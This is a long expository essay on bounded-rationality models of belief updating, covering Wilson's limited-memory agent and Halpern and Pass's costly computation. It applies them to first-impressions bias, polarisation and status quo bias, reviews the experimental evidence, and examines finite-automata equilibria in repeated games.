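Because Wilson's agent occasionally leaves the end states, his first impressions don't last forever. Wilson compares sequences that begin with a block of high signals to sequences of the same signals that end with the block. In a short run, the block has more effect at the beginning. An agent with three states who hears high, low, low will most likely finish in state 3, and one who hears low, low, high will most likely finish in state 1. Over a long enough run, the block has more effect at the end, because the agent's latest signals can still move him but where he started no longer matters.

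The best three-state agent from the previous section expects about a thousand signals. A signal's influence is how much his expected belief would change if that signal had been the opposite. By direct calculation, the influence of his first signal halves about every 33 signals, and after around 150 signals the latest signal has more influence than the first. By the time he has to choose, the first signal usually has little influence left.

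In the long run, late evidence counts for more than early evidence, but even the latest signal has little influence. Whether it is high or low changes his expected belief by only about one and a half percentage points, because he is nearly always in an end state and ignores most of what he hears there.

An agent who pays for his signals behaves differently in the long run because once he stops buying them, he doesn't start again. If he stopped after a misleading signal, he remains just as wrong even if a thousand more signals are available.

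### Too confident, then not confident enough

The table above also shows that limited memory makes the agent overreact to his first signals. After the low signal, the agent with four states who leaned to L is 93% sure of L, while someone who remembers everything is 84% sure. He overreacts because each move between states counts as two signals. With N states, he can also never be surer than a person who has heard N − 1 more signals for one side than for the other.

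For an agent with five states who starts in the middle and hears only high signals, each right 70% of the time, the results are:

| High signals heard | Confidence of someone who remembers everything | Confidence of the agent with five states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 96.7% |

The agent is too confident after a little evidence and not confident enough after a lot. Wilson proves that, in general, he is almost always overconfident when one side leads by fewer than N − 1 signals and always underconfident when it leads by more.

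Wilson's definition of overconfidence compares only how sure the agent is and ignores which hypothesis he favours. Suppose the agent with five states hears two low signals and then three high ones. He probably stays in state 1, 97% sure of L, while a person who remembered all five signals would be 70% sure of H. Wilson counts him as overconfident, but he also favours the less likely hypothesis.

The best use of a limited memory leaves the agent too confident after a single signal, because he can't tell whether he reached state 4 after one signal or after five hundred. His confidence is right on average, since H is true 84.5% of the time over all the occasions on which he might be in state 4. Only someone who knows that he has heard just one signal can tell that he is too confident. He could avoid overreacting if he never left the end states, but then his final answer would be less accurate.

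A similar error occurs when some signals are stronger than others. Suppose that half of all faulty machines set off an alarm and only a tenth of sound ones do. An alarm should multiply the odds of a fault by 5, and silence should divide them by 1.8 (0.9/0.5). In Wilson's model, when the agent expects a long run of signals, a move to the next state changes the odds by a factor of 9 (5 × 1.8) in either direction, so the agent treats alarms and silences as equally strong evidence. Wilson says the agent responds too much to the weak signal and too little to the strong one. That is true of the two relative to each other, but when the agent does move, it moves too far after both signals, by a factor of 9 instead of 5 after an alarm and 9 instead of 1.8 after a silence.

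### Staying with what one has

People are also more likely to choose an option if they already have it, which economists call status quo bias. Halpern and Pass explain it by the effort of analysing the alternatives. They assume that a person can choose only an option she has analysed or the one she already has, which she knows from experience.

Suppose an employee's health plan is worth 70 to her. Her employer introduces a new one that is equally likely to be worth 60 or 90, and finding out which would cost her 12 in time and trouble. (The numbers are only an illustration.) If she analyses the new plan, she will switch if it is worth 90 and otherwise keep the old one, so she expects

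½ × 90 + ½ × 70 − 12 = 68.

If she does nothing, she has 70, so she does nothing.

A newly hired colleague with the same tastes has no plan yet and must analyse at least one before he can choose. He expects 75 − 12 = 63 if he analyses only the new plan, 70 − 12 = 58 if he analyses only the old one, and 80 − 24 = 56 if he analyses both. He therefore analyses the new plan and takes it. The two employees have the same tastes but choose differently because only the new one has to analyse a plan.

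The new plan is worth more on average (75) than 70, so the employee who already has a plan would do better to switch without any analysis. The newcomer would also take the new plan without analysing it, and the bias would disappear. The explanation therefore depends on the rule against choosing a plan one hasn't analysed. That rule is reasonable if a bad plan could be disastrous, but then we should include the disaster in the plans' values instead of forbidding the choice.

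The idea that the cost of analysis could cause the bias comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, who list it among several explanations, including aversion to losses and the wish to avoid regret. They studied the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees in 1986. In 1980, 62% of enrolled employees had the standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, and over the next few years several competitors became available. If people chose purely on their preferences, employees of the same age should make similar choices whenever they joined. They didn't, as the percentages in the standard plan show:

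| Age | First enrolled in 1985 or 1986 | First enrolled before 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–31 | 6.4% | 27.4% |
| 32–41 | 12.4% | 33.0% |
| 42–51 | 22.7% | 43.1% |
| 52–61 | 24.7% | 50.0% |

Few people ever changed plans, and only 3.6% did so between 1986 and 1987. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that members would have had to switch about ten times as often for existing members' choices to come close to those of new members.

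The one exception was a version of its plan that Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced in 1985, with lower premiums and higher deductibles. In the first year, 466 members of the standard plan moved to it, and it was about equally popular with old and new enrollees. This fits the explanation based on the effort of analysis, because someone who knows the standard plan can easily understand a cheaper version of it, whereas the rival plans worked differently and there were several to compare.

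But the cheaper version also let members keep choosing their own doctors. People may have stayed with Blue Cross/Blue Shield to keep a doctor they knew, rather than to avoid the effort of thinking about the choice. *Switching costs, price sensitivity and health plan choice (2002)* gives some support to this explanation. It reports that younger, healthier employees were two to four times as sensitive to premiums as older employees who had recently been in hospital or been diagnosed with cancer, and those older patients presumably had the most to lose from changing doctors. It also found that new hires were more sensitive to premiums than existing employees, as both explanations would predict.

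Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in questionnaires that the bias grows with the number of options. They illustrate this with an imaginary election, in which being the incumbent would raise a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 59% in an otherwise even race between two, and from 25% to 38.5% in one between four. Halpern and Pass suggest that analysis may have an initial cost that rises with the number of options, whichever of them the person goes on to examine. In the health-plan example, analysing the new plan raises the employee's expected result from 70 to 80, so she will do it if it costs 9. If a longer list of plans adds 2 to the cost, she won't. But a longer list may also contain better plans, so the explanation requires the cost to grow faster than the benefit.

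### How the two explanations differ

An agent that must spend money or effort on evidence eventually stops looking at it, while an agent with few memory states looks at all the evidence but can't store it all. Both can start with the same leaning, have the same evidence available, and reach the same wrong conclusion. An experimenter could tell them apart by separately varying how much money or effort the evidence takes and how the agent can record it.

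Take the two agents who start at 30%, leaning towards L, and encounter a low signal followed by two high ones. If signals become free, A reads all three and ends at 50%. Signals were already free for the agent with four states, so he still probably ends at 7%. Now suppose that signals cost A 0.04 again, but both agents can write down what they read. The agent with four states can count his notes and reach 50%. A stops after the low signal, so his notes contain only that signal and he remains at 16%.

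An experimenter would have trouble making evidence effortless for human subjects. Halpern and Pass have in mind the effort of absorbing a signal, such as reading a newspaper article or watching a film attentively. Putting a report in front of someone, or reading it aloud, doesn't remove that effort. The experimenter would have to give her subjects a reason to take in every report, perhaps by paying them for correct answers about each one. She would also need to make the notes easy to use, because working through ten pages of them would take effort too.

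## Do these models explain human bias?

An agent that pays for evidence, or can't store it all, sometimes gives too much weight to what it heard first, and two such agents sometimes move apart. Getting from there to a conclusion about people takes a longer argument:

1. People have limited memory, and thinking costs them time and effort.
2. An agent that makes the best use of such limited means shows first-impressions bias and belief polarisation.
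3. People come close to the best use of their means.
4. So people have these biases because they use their means well, and the biases are rational.

These models can explain a human bias only if people's limits are of the right kind and size to produce it. For example, a limit that matters only after a juror has heard fifty witnesses can't explain why the juror ignores the third. The explanation also assumes that people have the bias, which is less certain for polarisation than it may seem.

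### The capital punishment experiment

Halpern and Pass cite a 1979 experiment on belief polarisation by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, which Wilson also models with her five-state agents. The psychologists recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters swapped the results for half of the students, so that neither result always came from the better method.

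The students first read a short statement of each result, and both sides tended to move towards it. Then they read a fuller account, with criticisms and replies, and tended to move back. They rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. By the end, supporters of capital punishment said they favoured it more than when they arrived, and opponents said they opposed it more.

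The effort of reading doesn't easily explain this. Halpern and Pass's agents polarise because they leave evidence unread, but these students read and judged both studies. Reading more about the study that contradicted their view also made them less inclined to accept it. In a 1996 experiment, Kari Edwards and Edward Smith found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, whereas an agent who stops once he is confident enough should spend less. People may save their effort for the reports most likely to contain a mistake, such as one that contradicts a well-supported belief, but that explanation needs a different model, in which the agent decides how hard to check a signal and not just whether to read it.

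Limited memory doesn't obviously explain the result either, since anyone can remember two studies. Wilson's agent expects hundreds of signals and uses the same rule from the start. Perhaps people form their political opinions from years of scattered news and apply the same habit in the laboratory. But Lord and colleagues didn't vary how much the students had to remember, so their results can't show whether this is right.

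Later experiments found weaker evidence of polarisation. Lord and colleagues had asked the students how their attitudes had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, students again said they had become more extreme, but the attitudes they stated before and after didn't show it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, and assigned the evidence at random. People on both sides moved a little towards the evidence they got. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), also describe polarisation as relatively hard to produce in experiments, and note that correcting misinformation doesn't usually strengthen people's belief in it. A good theory should therefore allow for polarisation without making it the normal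 response to mixed evidence.

### Divergence that one can and can't predict

A Bayesian can't expect her belief to rise or fall on average. If she is 80% sure of something today, the average of how sure she might be tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is, must also be 80%. If it were 85%, she would already have reason to be 85% sure.

She can still expect agreement. Suppose she thinks a newspaper has a 90% chance of supporting her view. If it does, her confidence rises to 85%, and if it doesn't, her confidence falls to 35%. The average is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%, which is her confidence before reading it. Bayesian agents can therefore choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe, as they do in *Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019). These agents also choose less informative signals as their beliefs become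 more precise, and eventually choose signals that carry no information.

We can apply the same test to the two readers from the last section, who finish 69 percentage points apart about 36% of the time and otherwise agree. For someone who knows that the readers' earlier signals cancel out, the expected gap between them falls from 40 points to about 25, so they move closer on average even though they sometimes move apart.

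The agent with four memory states fails the test, but this doesn't help explain polarisation. In his lowest state, he gives H a probability of about 7% and can only stay there or move up to 30%, so if he understood his own memory, he would expect to become less extreme.

These models therefore explain why people sometimes disagree more after seeing the same evidence, but not why people with opposing views would disagree more on average over all the evidence they might get. The 1979 experiment doesn't show that disagreement grows on average, because the experimenters always supplied one study for each side. An experimenter who chooses the evidence can make even two perfect Bayesians disagree more.

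Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp gave examples of this in 2014. Gelpí and colleagues adapted one about a patient who has one of four invented diseases. Two are "allozedic" (AL1 and AL2) and two are "hypozedic" (HY1 and HY2). A test names the right disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The following base rates give nearly the same results as theirs:

| Patients per thousand | AL1 | AL2 | HY1 | HY2 |
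|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor's clinic | 50 | 300 | 400 | 250 |
| Second doctor's clinic | 400 | 250 | 50 | 300 |

The first doctor starts out 65% sure that the disease is hypozedic, and the second is 65% sure that it is allozedic. Two tests come back, one indicating AL1 and the other HY1. Both doctors conclude that the patient probably has one of those two. The first doctor knows that HY1 is eight times as common as AL1, so she becomes 82% sure that the disease is hypozedic. By similar reasoning, the second becomes 82% sure that it is allozedic. If the tests had indicated AL2 and HY2, both doctors would have ended at 50%.

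They agree about how accurate the test is but disagree about how likely an allozedic patient is to have AL1, so the same results count as evidence for different conclusions. Political disagreements can work the same way. Gelpí and colleagues give the example of a study that supports vaccines. Someone who thinks scientists are honest will take it as evidence that vaccines are safe, while someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous may take it as evidence that scientists manipulate data. This explanation doesn't involve any limit on thinking.

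Choosing what to pay attention to can also make people's beliefs diverge, in a way that an observer who knows the truth could predict. In *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024), what an agent pays attention to depends on how much she values what she already has. Suppose a new policy is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100. Anna's present policy is worth 75 to her, so she only needs to find out whether the new one is worth 100. Ben's is worth 25 to him, so he only needs to find out whether the new one is worth 0. If the truth is 50, Anna learns that it isn't 100, and her estimate falls from 50 to 25. Ben learns that it isn't 0, and his estimate rises from 50 to 75. Both began with the correct estimate and moved away from it for good reason. Neither could have predicted the direction of the change, because Anna had a one in three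 chance of learning that the policy was worth 100, and Ben had a one in three chance of learning that it was worth 0.

Novák and colleagues tested the mechanism in a laboratory experiment and report that it produced systematic polarisation. They also found that people prefer information that is simple and certain. People may prefer simple information because it takes less effort to process. Their preference for certainty is harder to explain as good use of attention, since a source that is 95% reliable may be nearly as useful for a decision as a perfect one.

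In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that people can be rational even if they can predict which way their own beliefs will move. In one of his examples, a person tries to complete a string such as P_A_ET to make a word, which is possible if a coin landed heads and impossible if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she is certain of heads, but if she doesn't, her evidence is ambiguous because there may be a word she should have seen.

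Suppose a person searches for a word that exists only if a fair coin landed heads, and she finds it 60% of the time when it exists. She then finds a word 30% of the time overall, and when she does, she is certain of heads. A Bayesian who knew these odds would drop to about 29% confidence in heads after failing to find a word, so her average confidence would stay at 50%. If the person drops only to 40%, her average rises to 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 40% = 58%. For someone who gets a real word when the coin lands tails instead, the average falls to 42%. Dorst ran an experiment of this kind and found that the two groups' average confidence did move apart.

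He thinks the smaller drop can be rational. The letters and her vocabulary already determine whether there is a word, much as a number determines whether it is prime, and she can't be sure she has responded to them correctly. One objection is that she could learn how often she misses a word and then use 29%. This is convincing for someone who has done hundreds of these puzzles, but less so for someone judging a single political argument, who has no similar record of missed flaws.

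### How close people come to the best use

Gelpí and colleagues gave the disease task to 314 American adults. When the test results should have made people more certain, 44.8% became more certain, compared with 30.5% in a control group whose results should have changed nothing. But the average change was only 2.3 points larger than in the control group, on a scale from −100 to 100, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the results should have made people less certain, their certainty fell by 32 points more than the control group's.

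Gelpí and colleagues compared these answers with models that track a limited number of guesses. Each model weights its guesses by how well they predict the test results, drops those that do badly, and sometimes tries a new one. With a hundred guesses, the model comes close to the ideal Bayesian, but with two it tends to move less than the ideal in either direction. The two-guess model fitted people best, and the data favoured it over the ideal by a factor of about 8.6.

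So in this task limited thinking makes people polarise less than they should, the opposite of what the argument for rational bias requires. The models also aren't proved to be the best use of two guesses. They are reasonable methods that approach the ideal as the number of guesses grows, but that is little evidence of how good they are with only two.

Other experiments point to a different effect of limited computation, namely that people learn too little from evidence. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, consider an agent who wants her new belief to be close to the one Bayes' rule recommends, but who pays a price λ for each unit by which she changes her old belief. (They measure both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The best compromise is

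new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the evidence)^(1/(1 + λ)),

where the probability of the evidence is the one that each hypothesis gives it, and ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. If λ is 0, this is Bayes' rule. If λ is 1, the exponent is ½, so evidence that should multiply the odds by four only doubles them.

*Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* compares the rule with experiments in which people watch an experimenter draw chips from one of two bags and say how likely each bag is to be the source. The average exponent on new evidence was 0.47 across eight papers, and 0.33 in the paper's own reanalysis of 127 observations from four papers. A later journal article with the same main title (2025) adds that the theory's predictions agree with several models of how a mind might carry out approximate Bayesian inference.

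These results fit poorly with Wilson's explanation. Suppose someone starts at 50% and sees a signal that is right 70% of the time. A Bayesian would move to 70%, a person with an exponent of 0.47 to about 60%, and Wilson's agent with five states to 84.5%. In her defence, the people in these experiments knew how reliable the draws were and didn't have to prepare for a long run of them. It is still a problem that one account based on limited resources predicts too much movement after a single signal and another predicts too little.

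The rule of Zhu and colleagues also can't produce first-impressions bias or polarisation, because if λ stays the same, a given signal multiplies the odds by the same factor whenever it arrives and whoever receives it. There is weak evidence for the opposite of first-impressions bias. Zhu and colleagues also estimated an exponent for the old belief, which was 0.90 across the eight papers. Taken literally, this means that each new signal reduces the influence of the earlier ones by a tenth, so the first of ten signals ends up with 39% of the influence of the last. But the reanalysis gave 0.95, with a margin of error that includes 1, and random error in people's reports would lower the estimate anyway.

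### Wanting to believe

People may also resist evidence because they like what they believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In a second study, with 1,206 adults, Gelpí and colleagues replaced the patient with problems such as an acidic lake or a crop pest in the participant's home state. Half read that fixing one possible cause would be expensive and would raise their own taxes by 5%. This made them see the issue as more relevant to themselves, but it had no significant effect on how they responded to the test results. The best model without motivated reasoning outperformed every model with it by a factor of more than 200.

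This is evidence against one form of motivated reasoning, in which people search for explanations they like. But the tax rise was imaginary, and the cause of a lake's acidity matters little to most people's lives. Gelpí and colleagues also found signs that personal relevance and politics affected people's beliefs before they saw any results. Liberals and moderates, for example, started out more inclined to blame human activity for the acidity.

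Religious belief is harder for these models to explain. In 1975, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave young Christians a fake news article about newly discovered letters in which the writers of the New Testament admitted to a fraud. Those who believed the article became more convinced that Jesus was divine. The models of the reader who pays for signals and the agent with four states can't account for this, because in both, beliefs never move against a signal the agent has taken in. The experiment was small, however, and Batson couldn't assign people at random to believe the article.

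The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued from behavioural evidence that people don't update their beliefs in a Bayesian way at all. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that this evidence doesn't undermine Bayesian accounts. Even if Haydar is right, it doesn't follow that limited computation explains the behaviour, because a full Bayesian with unusual background beliefs could behave the same way.

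### A cost for every behaviour

Explaining behaviour by the cost of computation faces a more general objection. Halpern and Pass show that for any strategy a program can carry out, we can set the costs of all other programs so high that the strategy is best whatever anyone else does. For example, if the program "convict if green" costs nothing and every other program costs 1,000, a juror who convicts everyone who wears green is choosing optimally. Halpern and Pass concede that one can therefore always "explain" a choice by saying that it would have been costly to switch.

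One reply to the objection that the general framework doesn't restrict behaviour is that people do stick with strategies they know aren't the best, because switching is a nuisance. That is true, but it gives us no way to tell when the explanation is wrong. A better reply is that the restrictions come from specific, natural costs, such as a cost for using memory, and were never supposed to come from the framework itself.

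This seems right to me only with an addition: once someone has named a cost, he has to keep to it. 

In the stopping problem, for example, a constant penalty per signal implies that an agent who has started reading signals should never quit at a tie. If people often do, the penalty isn't constant. The theory could be adjusted by assuming that people get tired and that later signals carry a larger penalty, but each such adjustment makes the theory easier to fit and less informative.

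Ordinary expected utility theory has the same problem, since some set of preferences will justify almost any single choice. Economists deal with it by measuring preferences in one situation and using them to predict choices in another, and one could do the same with the effort of computation. Suppose a person stops at a lead of two when a right answer pays £1. She must then value the effort of reading each signal at between about 2.8 and 5.9 pence. If the prize rises to £2, she should wait for a lead of three, unless her value is at the very top of that range. Two such readers who start with opposite leanings should then finish opposed about 15% of the time instead of 36%. If the rate doesn't fall this way, the effort of reading doesn't explain their disagreement.

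Halpern and Pass suggest a similar test for memory. If people play a repeated game differently when a counter shows how many rounds remain, then remembering the round number without it probably takes effort. They point out that competitive swimmers use lap counters.

The evidence rarely meets this standard. For instance, Zhu and colleagues use their rule to reproduce the way children's reasoning becomes more Bayesian with age, by lowering the cost of computation in even steps from 1 for preschoolers to 0.1 for adults. Nobody measured those costs, so this result shows only that the theory is compatible with the trend. Zhu and colleagues also find that people give less weight to evidence when it is more informative. A fixed cost λ can't explain this, because it gives all evidence the same weight. They reproduce the pattern by fixing the total cost of each change of belief, which makes the agent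 more like one with a cap.

Experiments with higher stakes raise doubts about whether people use their effort well. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for right answers to problems that people often get wrong, for example by ignoring base rates. The students took about 40% longer than with ordinary stakes, as one would expect if people weigh effort against reward, but their answers improved very little or not at all. They may have reached the limit of their ability or spent the extra time on the wrong method. The experiments didn't test polarisation, but they make it harder to assume that a bias must save enough effort to justify the errors it causes.

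### A good policy and a justified belief

People could make the best use of their limited mental resources and still hold unreasonable opinions. Psychologists who model the mind as Bayesian usually assume that it approximates Bayes' rule with a method that takes less computation. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* argues that even successful models of this kind are far from showing that the brain reasons like a capable data scientist. It allows that calling the brain rational given its limits may make sense as a research method.

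The reader who stopped after two signals for 0 is justified in being 84.5% sure of 0, because that is exactly what those signals support. He knows that there are more signals and that he could be better informed, but he has no reason to think that the rest favour 1. One might still blame him for not reading more if his mistake would hurt somebody else. For example, a juror who risks a stranger's freedom to save himself an hour's effort has ignored most of the harm that a wrong verdict could do.

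His defence, that reading takes effort, also covers only evidence he would have had to work for. Suppose the reader who ended up on the other side tells him every signal she has seen, and he understands her. He then has two signals for 0 and three for 1, so he should be 70% sure of 1. If he stays 84.5% sure of 0, he can't use that defence.

The agent with four memory states is a harder case because he has to start with a leaning that no evidence supports. He can say that he cannot tell that he is at the beginning, and that people in his memory state are right as often as they think they are. That is a good reason to use the rule. But an observer who knows that the agent has received no signals also knows that his opinion has no evidence behind it, however well the rule will serve him over the next thousand signals.

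## Games between players who pay to compute

When an agent's outcome also depends on what other agents do, its best program depends on the programs they use. Halpern and Pass extend their model to such situations, which they call machine games.

In a machine game, each player has a type, which the others may not know, and picks a program that reads it and outputs an action. His utility can depend on every player's type, action and computing cost. Other players' costs can matter on a quiz show, for example, where taking two seconds to think is fine if the rival needs three. A Nash equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only his own. As in the one-person theory, the players are assumed to know what every program costs and to find the best one at no computing cost.

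### Counting to the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get −3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. A player gets 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

In the standard theory, playing the game a known number of times doesn't lead the players to cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect then, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate, sometimes in every round.

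Halpern and Pass explain this by the price of memory. They consider tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. But a player who does this has to keep track of the round number. Suppose that any program that uses memory costs at least α, and that a payoff in round m counts for δᵐ times its face value, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. In a game of N rounds, with N above 2, counting is then not worth its price if

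α ≥ 2δᴺ.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 rounds, a player gains 2 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0103, by defecting in the last round. Cooperating throughout is worth about 26.9 to each player, so a penalty for using memory can be tiny by comparison and still outweigh the gain.

A player who doesn't count rounds could still defect earlier or at random. Defecting for the first time in round 49 gains 2 × 0.9⁴⁹ = 0.0115, but the opponent then defects in round 50, and the player loses at least 6 × 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.0309. Earlier defections lose more. A program without memory might defect with some small probability whenever it sees cooperation, but it is at least as likely to defect for the first time in round 49 as in round 50, and the net loss from defecting first in round 49 (0.0194) is larger than the gain from defecting first in round 50. So tit for tat is the best reply to itself, and it is an equilibrium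 for both players to use it.

Shorter games need a higher price. A price of 0.1 is enough in games of at least 29 rounds, and a price of 1 is enough in games of at least 7.

The discounting is hard to believe for a half-hour laboratory game, since it reduces the value of the fiftieth round to about half a percent of the undiscounted amount. Without discounting, the last-round gain is always 2. Halpern and Pass point out that the argument still works if the cost of memory grows without limit as the game gets longer. For example, if counting takes one state per round and each state costs 0.05, counting is no longer worthwhile after about 40 rounds. But a program that counts in binary needs only six digits for 50 rounds, so each digit would have to cost about a third of a unit to offset the gain.

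Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program that always defects needs no memory either, and nobody can do better than defect against it. Reducing players' payoffs for using memory makes cooperation stable once they reach it, but the explanation doesn't imply that they will reach it.

### How a limit can help both players

With no penalty for using memory, both players defect in all 50 rounds and end with −26.9 each. With a small penalty, both can end with +26.9. The penalty helps them because it makes a promise to keep cooperating believable. Each player would like to be able to defect at the end, but cooperation unravels because his opponent knows he will. A player has in effect promised to keep cooperating if his opponent can see that the penalty for counting rounds exceeds what he would gain by defecting at the end.

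Halpern and Pass describe an equilibrium in which the players cooperate until the last round even though only one of them pays for memory. That player plays tit for tat, while the other defects in the last round. The price of memory has to be somewhat higher than when both players pay, about 0.022 in the 50-round game, because the paying player could otherwise gain by also counting rounds and defecting from round 49.

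A cap on memory has a similar effect. An automaton that cooperates 49 times and then defects needs 50 states, because if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, while its opponent kept cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. So if both players have at least two states but fewer than 50, tit for tat is an equilibrium of the 50-round game even without discounting.

The caps can be much larger than that. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, obtains cooperation with caps that are "possibly very large". Players with so many states could count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to fill their memory with something else. According to Halpern and Pass, the players make random moves for a while at the start and then have to remember them. Halpern and Pass object that such strategies are too complicated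 to explain why ordinary people cooperate. The result still shows what limited players could do, and Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, extends it well beyond the prisoner's dilemma.

Limits can't help both players when one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they don't. A player with a large enough automaton can eventually predict a smaller one and win every round. But Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes a theorem of Elchanan Ben-Porath about how large it must be. If the smaller automaton has n states and the larger one's size grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the smaller player can still do almost as well as if the two were equal in size. The smaller player does this by repeating a long random sequence that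 the opponent has too few states to learn.

### Threats that nobody uses

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about cooperation. His players repeat the game forever and care about their average payoff. Between two automata with the same average payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states, but they won't accept a lower average payoff to save states.

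In Rubinstein's model, tit for tat needs two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. If both players use it, neither ever enters the defecting state, so each can drop that state and save its cost without changing any move. Tit for tat therefore isn't an equilibrium. A player who drops the state always cooperates, and his opponent then does best to defect. Halpern and Pass get a different answer, partly because their players receive the opponent's last move as an input and respond to it directly, so tit for tat counts as memoryless.

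In Rubinstein's game, a threat can survive only if the automaton also uses the threatening state in normal play. His payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. Suppose each player alternates between cooperating and defecting, in opposite rounds. Each averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1, half of what steady mutual cooperation would give. If one player defects when it is his turn to cooperate, the other stays in his defecting state until the first cooperates. Both players use that state regularly, so neither gains by dropping it, and the arrangement is stable.

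Steady cooperation is possible if the players defect for a while at the start, because they then use their punishing states at least once. This is a Nash equilibrium when players choose their automata once and for all. Rubinstein rejects it because he requires automata to remain optimal throughout the game, and each player would want to drop the punishing states once the opening was over. He compares dropping unused states to the decay of institutions and skills that people don't use regularly.

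Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop this extra requirement and study ordinary Nash equilibrium. Each move by one player must then always go with the same move by the other. The players can combine rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or take turns exploiting each other, but they can't, for example, both cooperate three times and then let one player defect alone.

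Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, show that this restriction depends on the price being infinitesimal. Rubinstein's players would add a million states to gain a penny. If each state instead has a small but real price, and players can choose their automata at random, then as the price approaches zero, equilibria can produce any combination of outcomes that gives each player more than the other could hold him down to. Hernández and Solan compare the equilibrium to a meeting of two strangers who exchange threats, then make a lot of small talk, then get down to business. The threats bring the punishing states into use. The business phase reuses a few states from the small talk, and because each player chose his automaton at random, the other would need many states to identify and exploit them.

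So whether costly memory supports cooperation depends heavily on what is penalized. Simulations in *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* also support this. A population of automata evolved to cooperate from a hostile start. Cooperation broke down when larger automata were penalized, but survived when automata were penalized for switching states often.

### A game with no equilibrium

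In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and both get 0 for a draw. The only equilibrium of the standard game is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass suppose that a program costs 1 if it always plays the same move and 2 if it randomises. We can then prove that there is no equilibrium:

1. Suppose there is one, and a player randomises in it. His expected payoff before costs is an average of what the three fixed moves would earn against his opponent, so at least one fixed move earns as much. It also costs 1 less, so he would gain by switching to it.
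2. Both players must therefore use fixed moves. At least one of them doesn't win. He could switch to the move that beats his opponent's, at no extra cost, so this isn't an equilibrium either.

The same proof works if randomising costs only a penny more. (Halpern and Pass have the player switch to the move that beats his opponent's likeliest one. That isn't always his best reply. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, rock does better than paper.)

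The same problem can arise without a direct penalty for randomising. In another version, the first 10,000 steps of any computation carry no penalty, but further steps lower the player's payoff. A player who can randomise only by tossing a fair coin can toss it twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, and scissors after tails then heads. After two tails he starts again. This makes the three moves equally likely, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

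A player who randomizes by tossing a fair coin can't play rock with probability exactly one third if his program has a time limit. Halpern and Pass (2008) give a short proof in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*. If the program makes at most T tosses, there are 2ᵀ equally likely sequences of tosses. If m of them lead to rock, the probability of rock is m/2ᵀ, which can't equal one third because 2ᵀ isn't divisible by 3.

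This version therefore has no equilibrium either. A fixed move is free, and some fixed move earns at least 0 against any opponent, and more than 0 against one who isn't perfectly random. So in equilibrium each player earns at least 0 after costs. Their payoffs before costs add up to zero, so both must earn exactly 0 and pay nothing. But a player who pays nothing has used at most 10,000 steps, so he isn't perfectly random, and his opponent could earn more than 0 with a fixed move.

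The missing equilibrium hardly matters in this case. Suppose both players toss the coin up to 10,000 times and play rock if they have seen only tails. The most either could gain by switching is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which has about 3,010 zeros after the decimal point. This is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing programs. Halpern and Pass note that some ε-equilibrium always exists and can guide play. However, its usefulness as a guide depends on the size of ε. In the version with costs of 1 and 2, every pair of programs leaves at least one player able to gain 1 or more, which is as much as winning the game is worth.

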